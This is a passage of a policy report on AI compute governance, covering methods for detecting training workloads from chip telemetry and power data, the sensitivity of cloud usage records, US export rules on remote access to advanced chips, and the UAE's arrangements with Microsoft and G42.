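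By 2024 researchers had programs, called classifiers, that used hardware readings to sort workloads with about 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this was good enough. The tests mostly used workloads that the researchers had run themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Three experiments in 2026 improved on this, each measuring at a different place. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into the chips. They made 1,404 runs, including training, answering queries, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Every second they recorded nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly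 flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. On undisguised work, it was at least 99.4% accurate on a chip model missing from its training data.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, most alarms could be wrong, because most work in a data centre may not be training. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which ten are training. At these rates it would catch about ten real cases and raise about 30 false alarms, so three out of four alarms would be wrong. A provider could question a customer because of an alarm, but cutting off a hospital because of one would be reckless.

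Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and performed 25 non-AI tasks, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, query answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models it hadn't been trained on. The probe doesn't depend on software that the operator could alter. But installing it requires physical access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp haven't shown that the method works on other chips. Monitoring all the ministry's chips this way would take 1,000 probes.

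One power meter for the whole building would be far more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested that idea on simulated data. Training has a rhythm that drifts as chips heat up or slow down, which makes it harder to detect. A simple test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of training when nothing drifted, but only 59% after a small drift. The paper's method uses a technique from sonar to follow the rhythm as it drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with a meter that took at least two readings a second.

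A day contains 288 five-minute observations, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by combining a whole day's readings into one test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Readings from real buildings may be noisier than the simulated ones. Other work that repeats at a similar interval, such as queries that a program sends on a schedule, can also trigger the alarm. The method is designed to detect one dominant training run and treats small training and fine-tuning jobs as background, so Kimpson and colleagues didn't test whether it could detect a job like the ministry's ten-day fine-tuning on 200 chips.

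These results all assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. All three teams found that detection was less reliable, to some degree, when the customer was uncooperative, although disguising the work often made it slower or more expensive. Ansari rates classification as ready to use only with cooperative customers.

Rahman and Tajdari's method needs counters that nobody has tampered with, so its reliability also depends on who operates the machines. A provider that runs the data centre controls the software that reads the counters, so it can reasonably trust the readings if the confidential computing setup lets it see them. If a local company or the ministry runs the site, the provider has to trust that operator or rely on tamper-resistant hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores inferring activity from timing and memory measurements when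 neither the chip nor its host is trustworthy, but this gives statistical hints of use rather than a dependable measurement.

Even a perfect classifier would show only whether a customer is training a model. That matters a great deal to a regulator worried about dangerous new models, but a provider serving a foreign government may be more worried about surveillance or military targeting, which can run on finished models. A clinic's system and a police database could produce much the same power readings.

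To tell them apart, someone has to look at the content or get proof about it. Confidential computing might supply that proof. The hardware could certify one fact that the customer agrees to disclose, for example that it ran a particular safety test on its model, and keep everything else hidden. Heim and colleagues thought this promising in 2024 but noted that nobody had fully validated it in production. It also needs the customer's consent, which a ministry with something to hide would presumably refuse.

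### What usage data gives away

The information a provider can get with lower levels of access can itself be sensitive for the customer, especially if the customer is a military or intelligence service.

An intelligence service with 1,000 dedicated chips might normally keep 35% of them busy, or 8,400 chip-hours a day, but use 90%, or 21,600 chip-hours, in the week before an operation. Anyone at the provider with access to the usage records could notice the increase on the first day. They wouldn't know what the service was working on, and the cause might be a software upgrade or a badly written program. But someone who had watched the account for a year would know what a normal week looked like, and could compare the increase with events in the news. Even the health ministry might object to the provider seeing its usage, since a sudden rise in doctors' queries could reveal an outbreak before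 the government announced it.

This is an inference from what the records contain, and none of the classification experiments tested it on a real government's workload. It is still a reasonable fear. Heim and colleagues warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through an oversight scheme. Providers can also act on such records. Microsoft, for example, used its own business records to review Israeli military use, without opening the customer's content.

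The obvious remedy is to make reports less precise. IFP's suggestion of annual figures in bands of ten percentage points would work quite well here. The surge raises the service's average for the year from 35% to about 36%, which is in the same band. A monthly figure would rise to about 48% and move up a band, so wide bands do little good if reports are frequent. A report delayed by six months can't warn anyone of an operation, though it may still help an analyst work out how the service prepares for one.

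Both remedies limit what a regulator learns from the provider, but not what the provider learns, since its control plane records each allocation as it happens. Heim and colleagues propose safeguards with the same gap. They suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, publish combined statistics, or report to the allied government of the country where the customer is based. The last idea makes sense for a private company in France or Japan. If the customer is the government, however, it would receive reports about itself, which would protect its secrets but give Washington little assurance.

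Keeping the detailed logs in the customer's custody hides more from the provider. At a dedicated site, the customer could pay a flat fee for all 1,000 chips, so the provider would no longer need chip-hours to calculate the bill. The provider would still need some data to find failing servers and intruders. If its own software still allocated the machines from abroad, the provider would see the surge anyway, so local logs are much less useful without a local control plane.

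The remaining option is a joint audit, in which an auditor acceptable to both sides could inspect the logs on site and report only whether the total stayed below an agreed limit. Avellar and Grunewald propose a version for export controls that discloses more. Cloud companies would compile each customer's total from allocation logs and bills, and send it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor. They describe the method as new and relatively invasive, and no system for accrediting such auditors existed when they wrote in the summer of 2026.

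| Remedy | Status | Can the provider still see a surge? |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse brackets | IFP's proposal for the export program | Yes |
| Delayed reports | EU rules already require large data centres to report their energy use after the year ends; for customers' computing, only an idea | Yes |
| Reports only on suspicion | Existing practice in banking; a proposal for cloud computing | Yes |
| Reports through an allied government | Heim and colleagues' proposal | Yes |
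| Local custody of logs | Exists in effect where a system has no outside connection; otherwise a term to negotiate | Yes, unless the control plane is local too |
| Joint audits | A proposal, with no accredited auditors yet | Depends on who holds the logs |

A health ministry could probably accept its provider seeing everything except the content of its work, as long as outsiders learned only a yearly range for how much computing it used. An intelligence service would want to keep both the logs and the control plane in its own facilities. The provider would then have to rely on the service's own account of how much it computes, unless the two could agree on an auditor.

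## What American export rules require the operator to know

American export rules require whoever runs advanced chips to find out certain things about the customers who use them, so a ministry and its provider can't settle everything about monitoring by contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that licenses exports of sensitive technology, administers these rules mostly with China in mind. The rules also affect customers with no Chinese connections, such as a health ministry in Malaysia, because the operator has to establish that the customer has no such connections.

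### Diverted chips and rented chips

American officials have long worried that a buyer in one country will secretly pass its chips on to another country. The current example is Megaspeed, a data centre company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of those chips may have gone to China.

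A Chinese company can get much the same computing by renting it, without smuggling. The chips stay in Malaysia, and engineers in Shanghai use them over the internet. American law allowed this for years. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power through a cloud was not subject to export rules, and repeated the advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

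The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap in November 2023 by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were shipped. The regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre abroad. BIS confirmed in 2026 that the requirement was still in force (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy chips for a site in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

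### Earlier attempts to monitor the cloud

In January 2024 Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers, and the foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Egan and Heim had suggested something similar a few months earlier, but only for the largest users. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model that could help malicious hackers, and estimate the number of operations involved. They would have needed to know roughly what a customer was doing as well as who it was. Commerce had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

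The Data Center Validated End User programme, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in October 2024, approves operators in advance. An approved operator can receive chips for its data centre without a separate licence for each shipment, but it must put security measures in place and meet other criteria. BIS wrote in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) that the programme aimed to "cultivate trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips. The programme lets the US government examine an operator before the chips leave, and the operator has a reason to comply afterwards because it will want more chips.

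Three months later the outgoing Biden administration tried to build a worldwide system partly on this idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined new chip controls with a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It would have required licences to export chips almost anywhere and limited how much computing power many countries could import.

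The framework measured computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If the health ministry's chips reach their 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second with 16-bit numbers, each chip has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

Small buyers would not have needed a licence. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes an exception for up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, which would have covered nearly 1,700 of the ministry's chips. A larger operator could apply to become a "universal" or "national" validated end user, with an allowance separate from its host country's. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced compute resources*, the owner of the chips was supposed to apply, which would have excluded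 a company that only ran them for someone else.

The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, also barred an approved operator from fine-tuning a controlled model with more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. An operator could hardly check this without recording how much computation each job used. No such limit applied to renting out machines to answer queries.

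American industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS, which had never enforced the framework, announced that it would not do so. The limits on fine-tuning remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally withdrew most of the framework, including the classification for model weights that the limits depended on.

Congress has also considered regulating the rental itself. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that Commerce could require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled chip over a network, even if the chip never moves. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. It will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

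### The rule of November 2026

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in November 2026 under the 2018 act, without first taking public comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to release it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule licenses the movement and use of chips abroad, rather than cloud services as such. Whether a licence is needed depends partly on who will use the chips remotely.

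The main new control applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to an entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide applications case by case.

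"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is 750 of the ministry's chips or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each. TPP measures capacity, not how long it is used. A Chinese customer with 800 of the ministry's chips for a weekend is therefore over the threshold, while one with 700 for a year is under it, though the second customer can do about 160 times as much computing.

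Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out several details that make the control broader than it first appears:

- Capacity counts across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as one system. An operator can't stay under the threshold just by spreading a customer over three connected buildings.
- The control also applies when the use changes after delivery. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer years after it bought its chips, it needs a licence then, even if the present owner had no part in the original sale.
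- Building a controlled American chip into a foreign-made server doesn't free it from the control, however small a part of the server's value the chip represents.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by persons in the listed places, which is more than the licence test needs. For example, a 5% Chinese shareholder in a Malaysian firm would not by itself trigger the licence requirement, because the firm's headquarters and parent are still in Malaysia, but the operator apparently has to find out about the shareholder anyway. Egan and Heim's proposed check would generally have ignored such a small holding.

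The text is less clear about whether an operator should combine the computing it supplies to all its Chinese customers. BIS refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for computing supplied to "companies". If a data centre supplied 100 chips to each of ten Chinese customers, it would be far below the threshold if each customer were counted separately, but above it if all 1,000 chips were counted together. A cautious operator will use the combined total until BIS clarifies the rule.

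Another part of the rule sets licence requirements according to the chips' destination. It restores the requirements that applied before the diffusion framework to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national security, missile technology and arms embargoes and include most of the Gulf. It also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Commerce sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

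Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, don't need the new licence for those five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This exclusion covers only the licence requirement based on destination. An American operator in Malaysia that rents 800 of the older chips to a Chinese company is still subject to the remote-access control, just as a Malaysian operator would be.

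The rule covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries, although Johnson described the data centres themselves as lying in those countries. It took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, not 90 days later as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported. The 90 days are for data centres that were already providing significant computing to the restricted companies, which must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way had 30 days' grace. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

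### A ministry that rents and a company that buys

Suppose Malaysia's health ministry wants to use 1,000 chips in Kuala Lumpur. It can rent them from an American operator or from a Malaysian company that buys and runs the same chips. Their combined TPP of 16,000,000 is above the remote-access threshold, but that doesn't matter as long as the user is a Malaysian ministry.

| | American operator rents to the ministry | Malaysian company buys and runs the chips |
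|---|---|---|
| Licence to bring the chips into Malaysia | No, subject to the reporting conditions | Yes; the exporter normally applies |
| Who reports to Commerce | The exporter, re-exporter or transferor of the chips, which may be the operator itself | The exporter supplies information with its application, and the licence may require later reports |
| Likely subject of the report | The chips and the American company receiving them | The chips, the buyer and the intended use |
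| Who checks the data centre's customers | The American operator | The Malaysian company |
| Licence if a Chinese company gets more than 12,000,000 TPP | Yes | Yes |

The ministry files nothing in either case. In its summary of the rule, BIS mentions only "certain reporting requirements" for the American exclusion. Whoever ships or transfers the chips must do the reporting, so the reports probably cover the delivery and its recipient and are unlikely to describe the ministry's workloads.

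The Malaysian company is in a weaker position than the table suggests, because BIS can refuse the licence, delay it or attach conditions. American export law bases jurisdiction on the origin of equipment as well as on territory and nationality, so a Malaysian company with no American owners, staff or offices must still get a licence from BIS before it rents more than a certain number of its own chips to a Chinese customer.

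Suppose the ministry lends 800 of its chips, which total 12,800,000 TPP, to a Chinese medical software firm to develop a diagnostic tool. The operator would need a licence even though its only contract is with the ministry, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access". An operator should therefore ask a government customer which other organisations will use the machines, and would be wise to forbid subletting without the operator's consent.

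The rule also weakens any option a ministry has negotiated to buy the machines at the end of its contract. In Malaysia, that purchase would move the chips from a company headquartered in the United States to a buyer that is not, which looks like a transfer within the country that needs a licence. The ministry might then have a contractual right to buy the chips but no permission to receive them, so it should apply for the licence well before it plans to leave.

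The rule restricts some customer governments. Iraq, for example, is an arms-embargoed country. Parts of BIS's text refer to "companies", but the control itself covers an "entity", which seems to include a ministry. An Iraqi ministry that wanted 800 chips in a Jordanian data centre would probably need the licence even for a harmless project, unlike the Malaysian ministry.

### Mostly identity, then quantity

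The November rule depends mainly on who the customer is. An operator has to know where the customer has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls it. If the customer has no such connection to a restricted country, the remote-access control requires little else. If it does, the operator also needs to know how much capacity the customer can use, which it can calculate from the number and model of the chips. It doesn't need chip-hours, utilisation or the customer's data for this.

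An operator can still comply with export rules when customers use confidential computing, but dishonest customers are harder to catch. If a Malaysian firm is a front for a Chinese AI developer, its ownership papers may look fine, while the evidence may be in prompts and code that the operator can't read. The operator would then have to rely on information such as payment records and login addresses.

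One exception in the rule does depend on the type of work. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social media company shows its users, don't need the remote-access licence. A Chinese retailer without a licence could rent 2,000 chips in Malaysia for recommendations, but not to train a large language model, so the operator has to know which the retailer is doing. The classifiers that detect training from power use or chip readings couldn't distinguish the two, because companies train recommender systems too. An operator could accept the retailer's written statement, ask to see some of the work, or perhaps have the hardware certify which program was running. Only hardware certification would keep the content private while giving the operator much assurance.

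The abandoned measures would have required the operator to know more about the customer's activity. The 2024 proposal called for information about large training runs, and the diffusion framework's limit on fine-tuning required counting the operations used for a specific kind of job. Neither relied on routinely reading the customer's data. American regulators have generally tried to infer dangerous work from the customer's identity and the amount of computing, which suits governments worried about the secrecy of their content but is less suitable for those that consider their size as a customer, or their choice of partners, secret.

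### The dispute over remote access

The argument for the rule is that a Chinese developer can benefit from computing power without owning the chips. It can train a model on rented machines in Malaysia and send the file back to China. It would be inconsistent to stop a company from buying 1,000 chips but let it rent 10,000. BIS warns that access at this scale could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other things. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step against loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years".

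The case for letting Chinese customers use American cloud services extends IFP's security argument for those services. A provider can monitor a company that rents its computing and cut off its access, but it can't do this to a company that uses smuggled or Chinese chips. The US government might therefore learn more about how much computing Chinese developers use, and when they begin a large training run, by letting them rent from an American provider than by driving them away.

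This is a good argument for a reporting system, but a weaker defence of the situation before November 2026. The providers could see their Chinese customers, but the US government had no general right to be told about them because the identification rule never took effect. Many of the data centres were not American. Cutting off a customer is also too late if it has already finished training and copied the model. A licence with reporting conditions could give the government some visibility and some control. BIS has left room for this by reviewing applications case by case, though much depends on whether it grants any.

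A Chinese company that rents computing from a data centre in Virginia uses chips that nobody has exported, so the rule, which concerns overseas data centres, appears not to cover the rental. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals. Until a law or rule does, access is least restricted in the United States, where American authorities can also most easily demand records. American policy on chips in China has not been entirely consistent. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of certain chip sales to China, on conditions that include know-your-customer checks against unauthorised remote access.

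Enforcement is probably the rule's main weakness. A Chinese developer could rent 700 of the older chips from each of five unconnected operators. It would then have 56,000,000 TPP, more than four times the threshold, but no single operator would supply more than the threshold or know about the other rentals. Five separate sites would be poorly suited to training one very large model, because the chips need to exchange results constantly, but they would be adequate for experiments and answering queries. Somebody would need to combine the operators' records to detect this, and the remote-access control doesn't obviously create a central register of them.

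BIS has tried to make host governments help with enforcement. It threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia's government therefore has its own reason to watch the data centres on its territory, including any that serve its ministries. This may improve enforcement, but a government could lose access to chips because of a private data centre that it has little day-to-day control over.

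Compliance will also cost money, because operators have to trace ownership through layers of holding companies, revise contracts and perhaps separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice now has reason to ask a lawyer whether its past contracts are a problem. Large American cloud companies have staff for this work, but a new Malaysian operator with 1,000 chips may have to hire them.

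The American exclusion adds to that disadvantage. It has a reasonable security justification, because Washington can inspect and punish a company at home more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur. But it lets AWS bring in chips subject to reporting requirements while a local competitor waits for a licence, so a foreign government may find it hard to tell whether the rule is meant to protect security or favour American business. An American headquarters is also an imperfect sign of good conduct, because American companies can fail to check their customers too. A Malaysian company can't qualify for the exclusion unless it has an American parent company. Approval based on an operator's security and record-keeping, as in the Validated End User programme, would let a careful Malaysian company earn similar treatment.

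## The United Arab Emirates: American operation inside a partner's borders

Since July 2026 the Department of Commerce has let G42, an AI company with close ties to the rulers of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), receive advanced chips without a licence. A careful Malaysian operator might hope for roughly the same treatment. G42's permission expires in April 2027, and to keep it the company must become American or apply again.

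The arrangement grew out of a partnership that began in April 2024. Microsoft runs AI data centres in the UAE, and both Microsoft and its partner company promise to meet American security standards. This is close to IFP's recommendation that an American company operate data centres on a partner country's soil. But the Emiratis have since gained the right to import and run a lot of hardware themselves, so they now need an American operator less.

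### An agreement between two companies

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

The US government's main worry was China. A House committee had found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. G42 promised to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and it gave up its investments in Chinese companies. A fund overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security adviser, reportedly took over those investments.

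Microsoft and G42 supported the deal with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the parties are the two companies. They consulted the American and Emirati governments closely on the drafting, and also took comments from members of both parties in Congress. In November 2025 Microsoft described the agreement as binding, and said it holds both companies to American standards or better in four areas:

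- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- know-your-customer checks

The text is unpublished, and Microsoft's descriptions of it don't cover who audits the companies, what happens if one of them breaks a promise, or whether American officials can see the records. A ministry would particularly want to know what the customer check requires of it. Microsoft already knows who owns the UAE's health ministry, but it might ask what the ministry does with its chips and which outsiders use them.

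Microsoft also owns part of G42, whose conduct it has vouched for. Smith's board seat probably gives him a better view of G42 than most outside auditors would get. But Microsoft would lose money if G42 lost Washington's trust, which weakens its incentive to report problems.

The most specific limits on access come from an export licence rather than the agreement. Two people familiar with the deal told Axios that Microsoft had to bar from the facility personnel from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on Commerce's Entity List of restricted parties. The ban covered the Chinese government, staff of organisations headquartered in China, and people physically in China. People in China could use the facility only remotely, so "access" presumably includes remote logins.

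The licence also barred Microsoft from letting people from those countries use the chips to train models. Microsoft can enforce most of this by checking identities. It would need to know the type of workload only if it accepted a Chinese customer for something other than training, and it can avoid this by turning such customers away.

The known limits all concern outsiders. The accounts from Axios and Microsoft describe no clear restriction on what the Emirati government itself does with the computing, though the "responsible AI" part of the agreement may rule out some uses. An interior ministry that wanted to run a surveillance system would apparently pass the customer check as easily as a hospital would.

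### From counted chips to licence-free imports

For the first two years, Commerce decided how much AI computing Microsoft could offer in the UAE. Smith said in November 2025 that the company had been about to run out of capacity there when its new licences arrived, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025). Without new licences, an Emirati customer could have been unable to expand even with a signed contract, a finished building and plenty of electricity.

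| Approval | Recipient | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration, including a licence reportedly approved in September 2024 | Microsoft | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in total |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | The equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as newer GB300s |
| November 2025 | G42 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| July 2026 | Emirati government agencies, eight American companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed and no quantity stated |

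Microsoft's figures are easy to misread because they express newer chips as an equivalent number of A100s, an older model. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of just under 5,000, compared with about 36,000 for a B200. If Microsoft converts by TPP, 60,400 A100s are equivalent to about 8,400 B200s, or to fewer of the more powerful GB300s.

G42 waited longer than Microsoft for approval, and Smith was still hoping it would come in early November 2025. Later that month the Department of Commerce authorised G42 to buy chips directly if it met security and reporting requirements. The authorised number was smaller than Microsoft's but probably represented at least four times as much computing power.

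In July 2026, BIS issued a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), that kept the general licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients. The list includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also includes the UAE's government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces.

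The exemption for agencies doesn't extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors. The federal health ministry could therefore import 1,000 chips and run them itself, while a state-owned hospital company would have to ask for approval. BIS refers to agencies "of the UAE" and doesn't mention the governments of the seven emirates, which leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers a department of the Abu Dhabi government.

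G42 and Core42 were the only Emirati companies on the first list. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that their approval covers chips but not the military and dual-use goods that the rule opened to others. Approval also doesn't override licence requirements based on end use or end user, so exports to an approved company could still need a licence because of a Chinese customer.

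BIS, which keeps an enforcement officer in the UAE, justified the change partly by the country's own export controls. It also cited the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Another government that adopted G42's security measures might therefore not get the same terms.

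### The plan for 500,000 chips a year

According to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE*, the two governments had agreed in May 2025 on a much larger plan for the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting that year. American companies would manage 400,000 of them and G42 would get the other 100,000.

The split concerns only who manages the machines, so an American company could rent its entire share to Emirati customers, including G42 and the government. Because the company would keep the control plane, IFP's security argument for selling a service instead of chips would apply to four-fifths of the country's chip imports.

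The approvals with published quantities fall far short of this. By the TPP conversion, Microsoft's September 2025 licences covered about 2% of one year's American share. G42's approval two months later covered about a third of G42's own one-year share. Other American companies may have received licences without announcing them, and approved importers haven't needed licences since July 2026, so licence figures are no longer a measure of how many chips are arriving.

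The plan centres on a five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, whose first phase includes a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, Khazna Data Centers, another G42 company, announced in December 2026 that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned campus, and was starting to commission them. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 200 megawatts would power roughly 100,000 chips, or a fifth of one year's imports under the plan.

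Microsoft and others have data centres elsewhere in the country, and Khazna is about to deliver a 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Even so, in late 2026 the UAE doesn't seem to have room for 500,000 new chips a year. For now, the pace of construction is probably limiting the plan more than export law is.

G42 is building the campus and will run it with several American companies, according to iFeng's *War in the Middle East Reaches AI Infrastructure* (2026). G42's subsidiary will probably control the buildings, power and cooling, while the American companies will probably control the software that allocates machines. Public accounts of the campus don't confirm this division for each task.

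It is unclear whether the four-to-one split still has much effect. The July rule contains no quota for either side. If G42 becomes an American company, all 500,000 chips could go to companies that count as American, even if neither Microsoft nor anyone else from outside the UAE manages an additional server.

### Abu Dhabi's government cloud

The Abu Dhabi government buys a service that combines Microsoft's platform with controls from Core42, an Emirati company. The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) announced the multi-year agreement with both companies in March 2025. The system is expected to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day between government bodies, residents and businesses, as part of a plan to automate every government process by 2027.

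Core42's Sovereign Public Cloud runs on Azure, and Core42 adds a "sovereign controls platform" named Insight. G42's chief executive says Insight lets government bodies keep sovereignty over their data. Such software usually enforces rules about where data may go and who may use it. But because Insight runs on top of Azure, it can control only what Azure allows, and Microsoft can change Azure.

None of the three parties has announced how they divide the most sensitive tasks.

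| Task | Who appears to perform it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Azure supplies the machines, with Insight on top | Whether Microsoft's or Core42's software has the final say on an agency's request |
| Scaling | Microsoft, within the capacity of its data centres | Whether the government has a guaranteed share of that capacity |
| Monitoring | Microsoft and Core42's parent both have to check customers under the 2024 agreement | Who sees each agency's usage data, and who else receives it |
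| Holding encryption keys | No named party | Whether Microsoft, Core42 or each agency holds them |
| Suspending the service | No named party | The permitted grounds, the notice period and who decides |

The entry for encryption keys, which is missing, matters most for secrecy. If each agency holds its own keys outside Azure, the arrangement could offer much of the protection of confidential computing, at least for stored records. If Core42 holds them, the agencies mostly have to trust Core42 instead of Microsoft.

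Core42 isn't a very independent check on the government either. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs its parent company, and he attended the signing as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the emirate's AI council. The government may see this as an advantage, since the local intermediary answers to people it already trusts. An individual department might be less pleased if a company connected to the national security adviser can see its usage data.

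Microsoft presumably has the technical means to suspend service, because every Azure customer depends on Azure's control plane. A contract could bar Microsoft from doing so except in narrow circumstances. Abu Dhabi has the money and political influence to ask for such a clause, but no public document shows that it did.

### What each side gave up

The UAE gained investment and much more computing power than it could have bought from China. Microsoft expects to invest $15.2 billion in the country between 2023 and 2029, including its stake in G42. Microsoft's data centres there offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own.

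In return, G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and so lost some of the bargaining power that comes from dealing with both sides, as Singapore does. It also accepted American standards for its own security and customer checks. The next concession may be larger, because the July rule gives G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies", a phrase that BIS doesn't define. Al Bayan's *Wall Street Journal: G42 Considers Selling Shares to American Investors* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Selling a minority of its shares might not be enough.

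Microsoft calls G42 "the UAE's sovereign AI company". If G42 becomes legally American, Abu Dhabi's government cloud will depend on two American companies, and the US government will be able to give orders to both because they are American. If Core42 also holds the encryption keys, American law might reach the keys as well as the records. That would weaken one of the main reasons for putting a local company between the government and Microsoft. G42 could instead stay Emirati and apply for approval, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide within 30 days.

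The United States secured the removal of Chinese equipment and a large market for American companies, through which it can see who uses the machines. In return, it mainly gave up the ability to delay. Until July 2026, the Commerce Department could hold back an Emirati agency by not answering its application. Now it would have to change a published rule, which is a far more conspicuous step to take against an ally. The department did keep the expiry date for G42.

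Critics think the United States conceded too much. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) describes their fear that China will end up renting G42's capacity. The November rule on remote access partly addresses this risk, but it works only if G42 recognises Chinese customers and reports them honestly, and an operator that controls its own logs is harder to check than Microsoft.

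Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the whole July rule and asked the Secretary of Commerce to testify about its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The rule promises a favourable review of licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family. That deal makes the official security reasons for the rule harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the rule was a favour.

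### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

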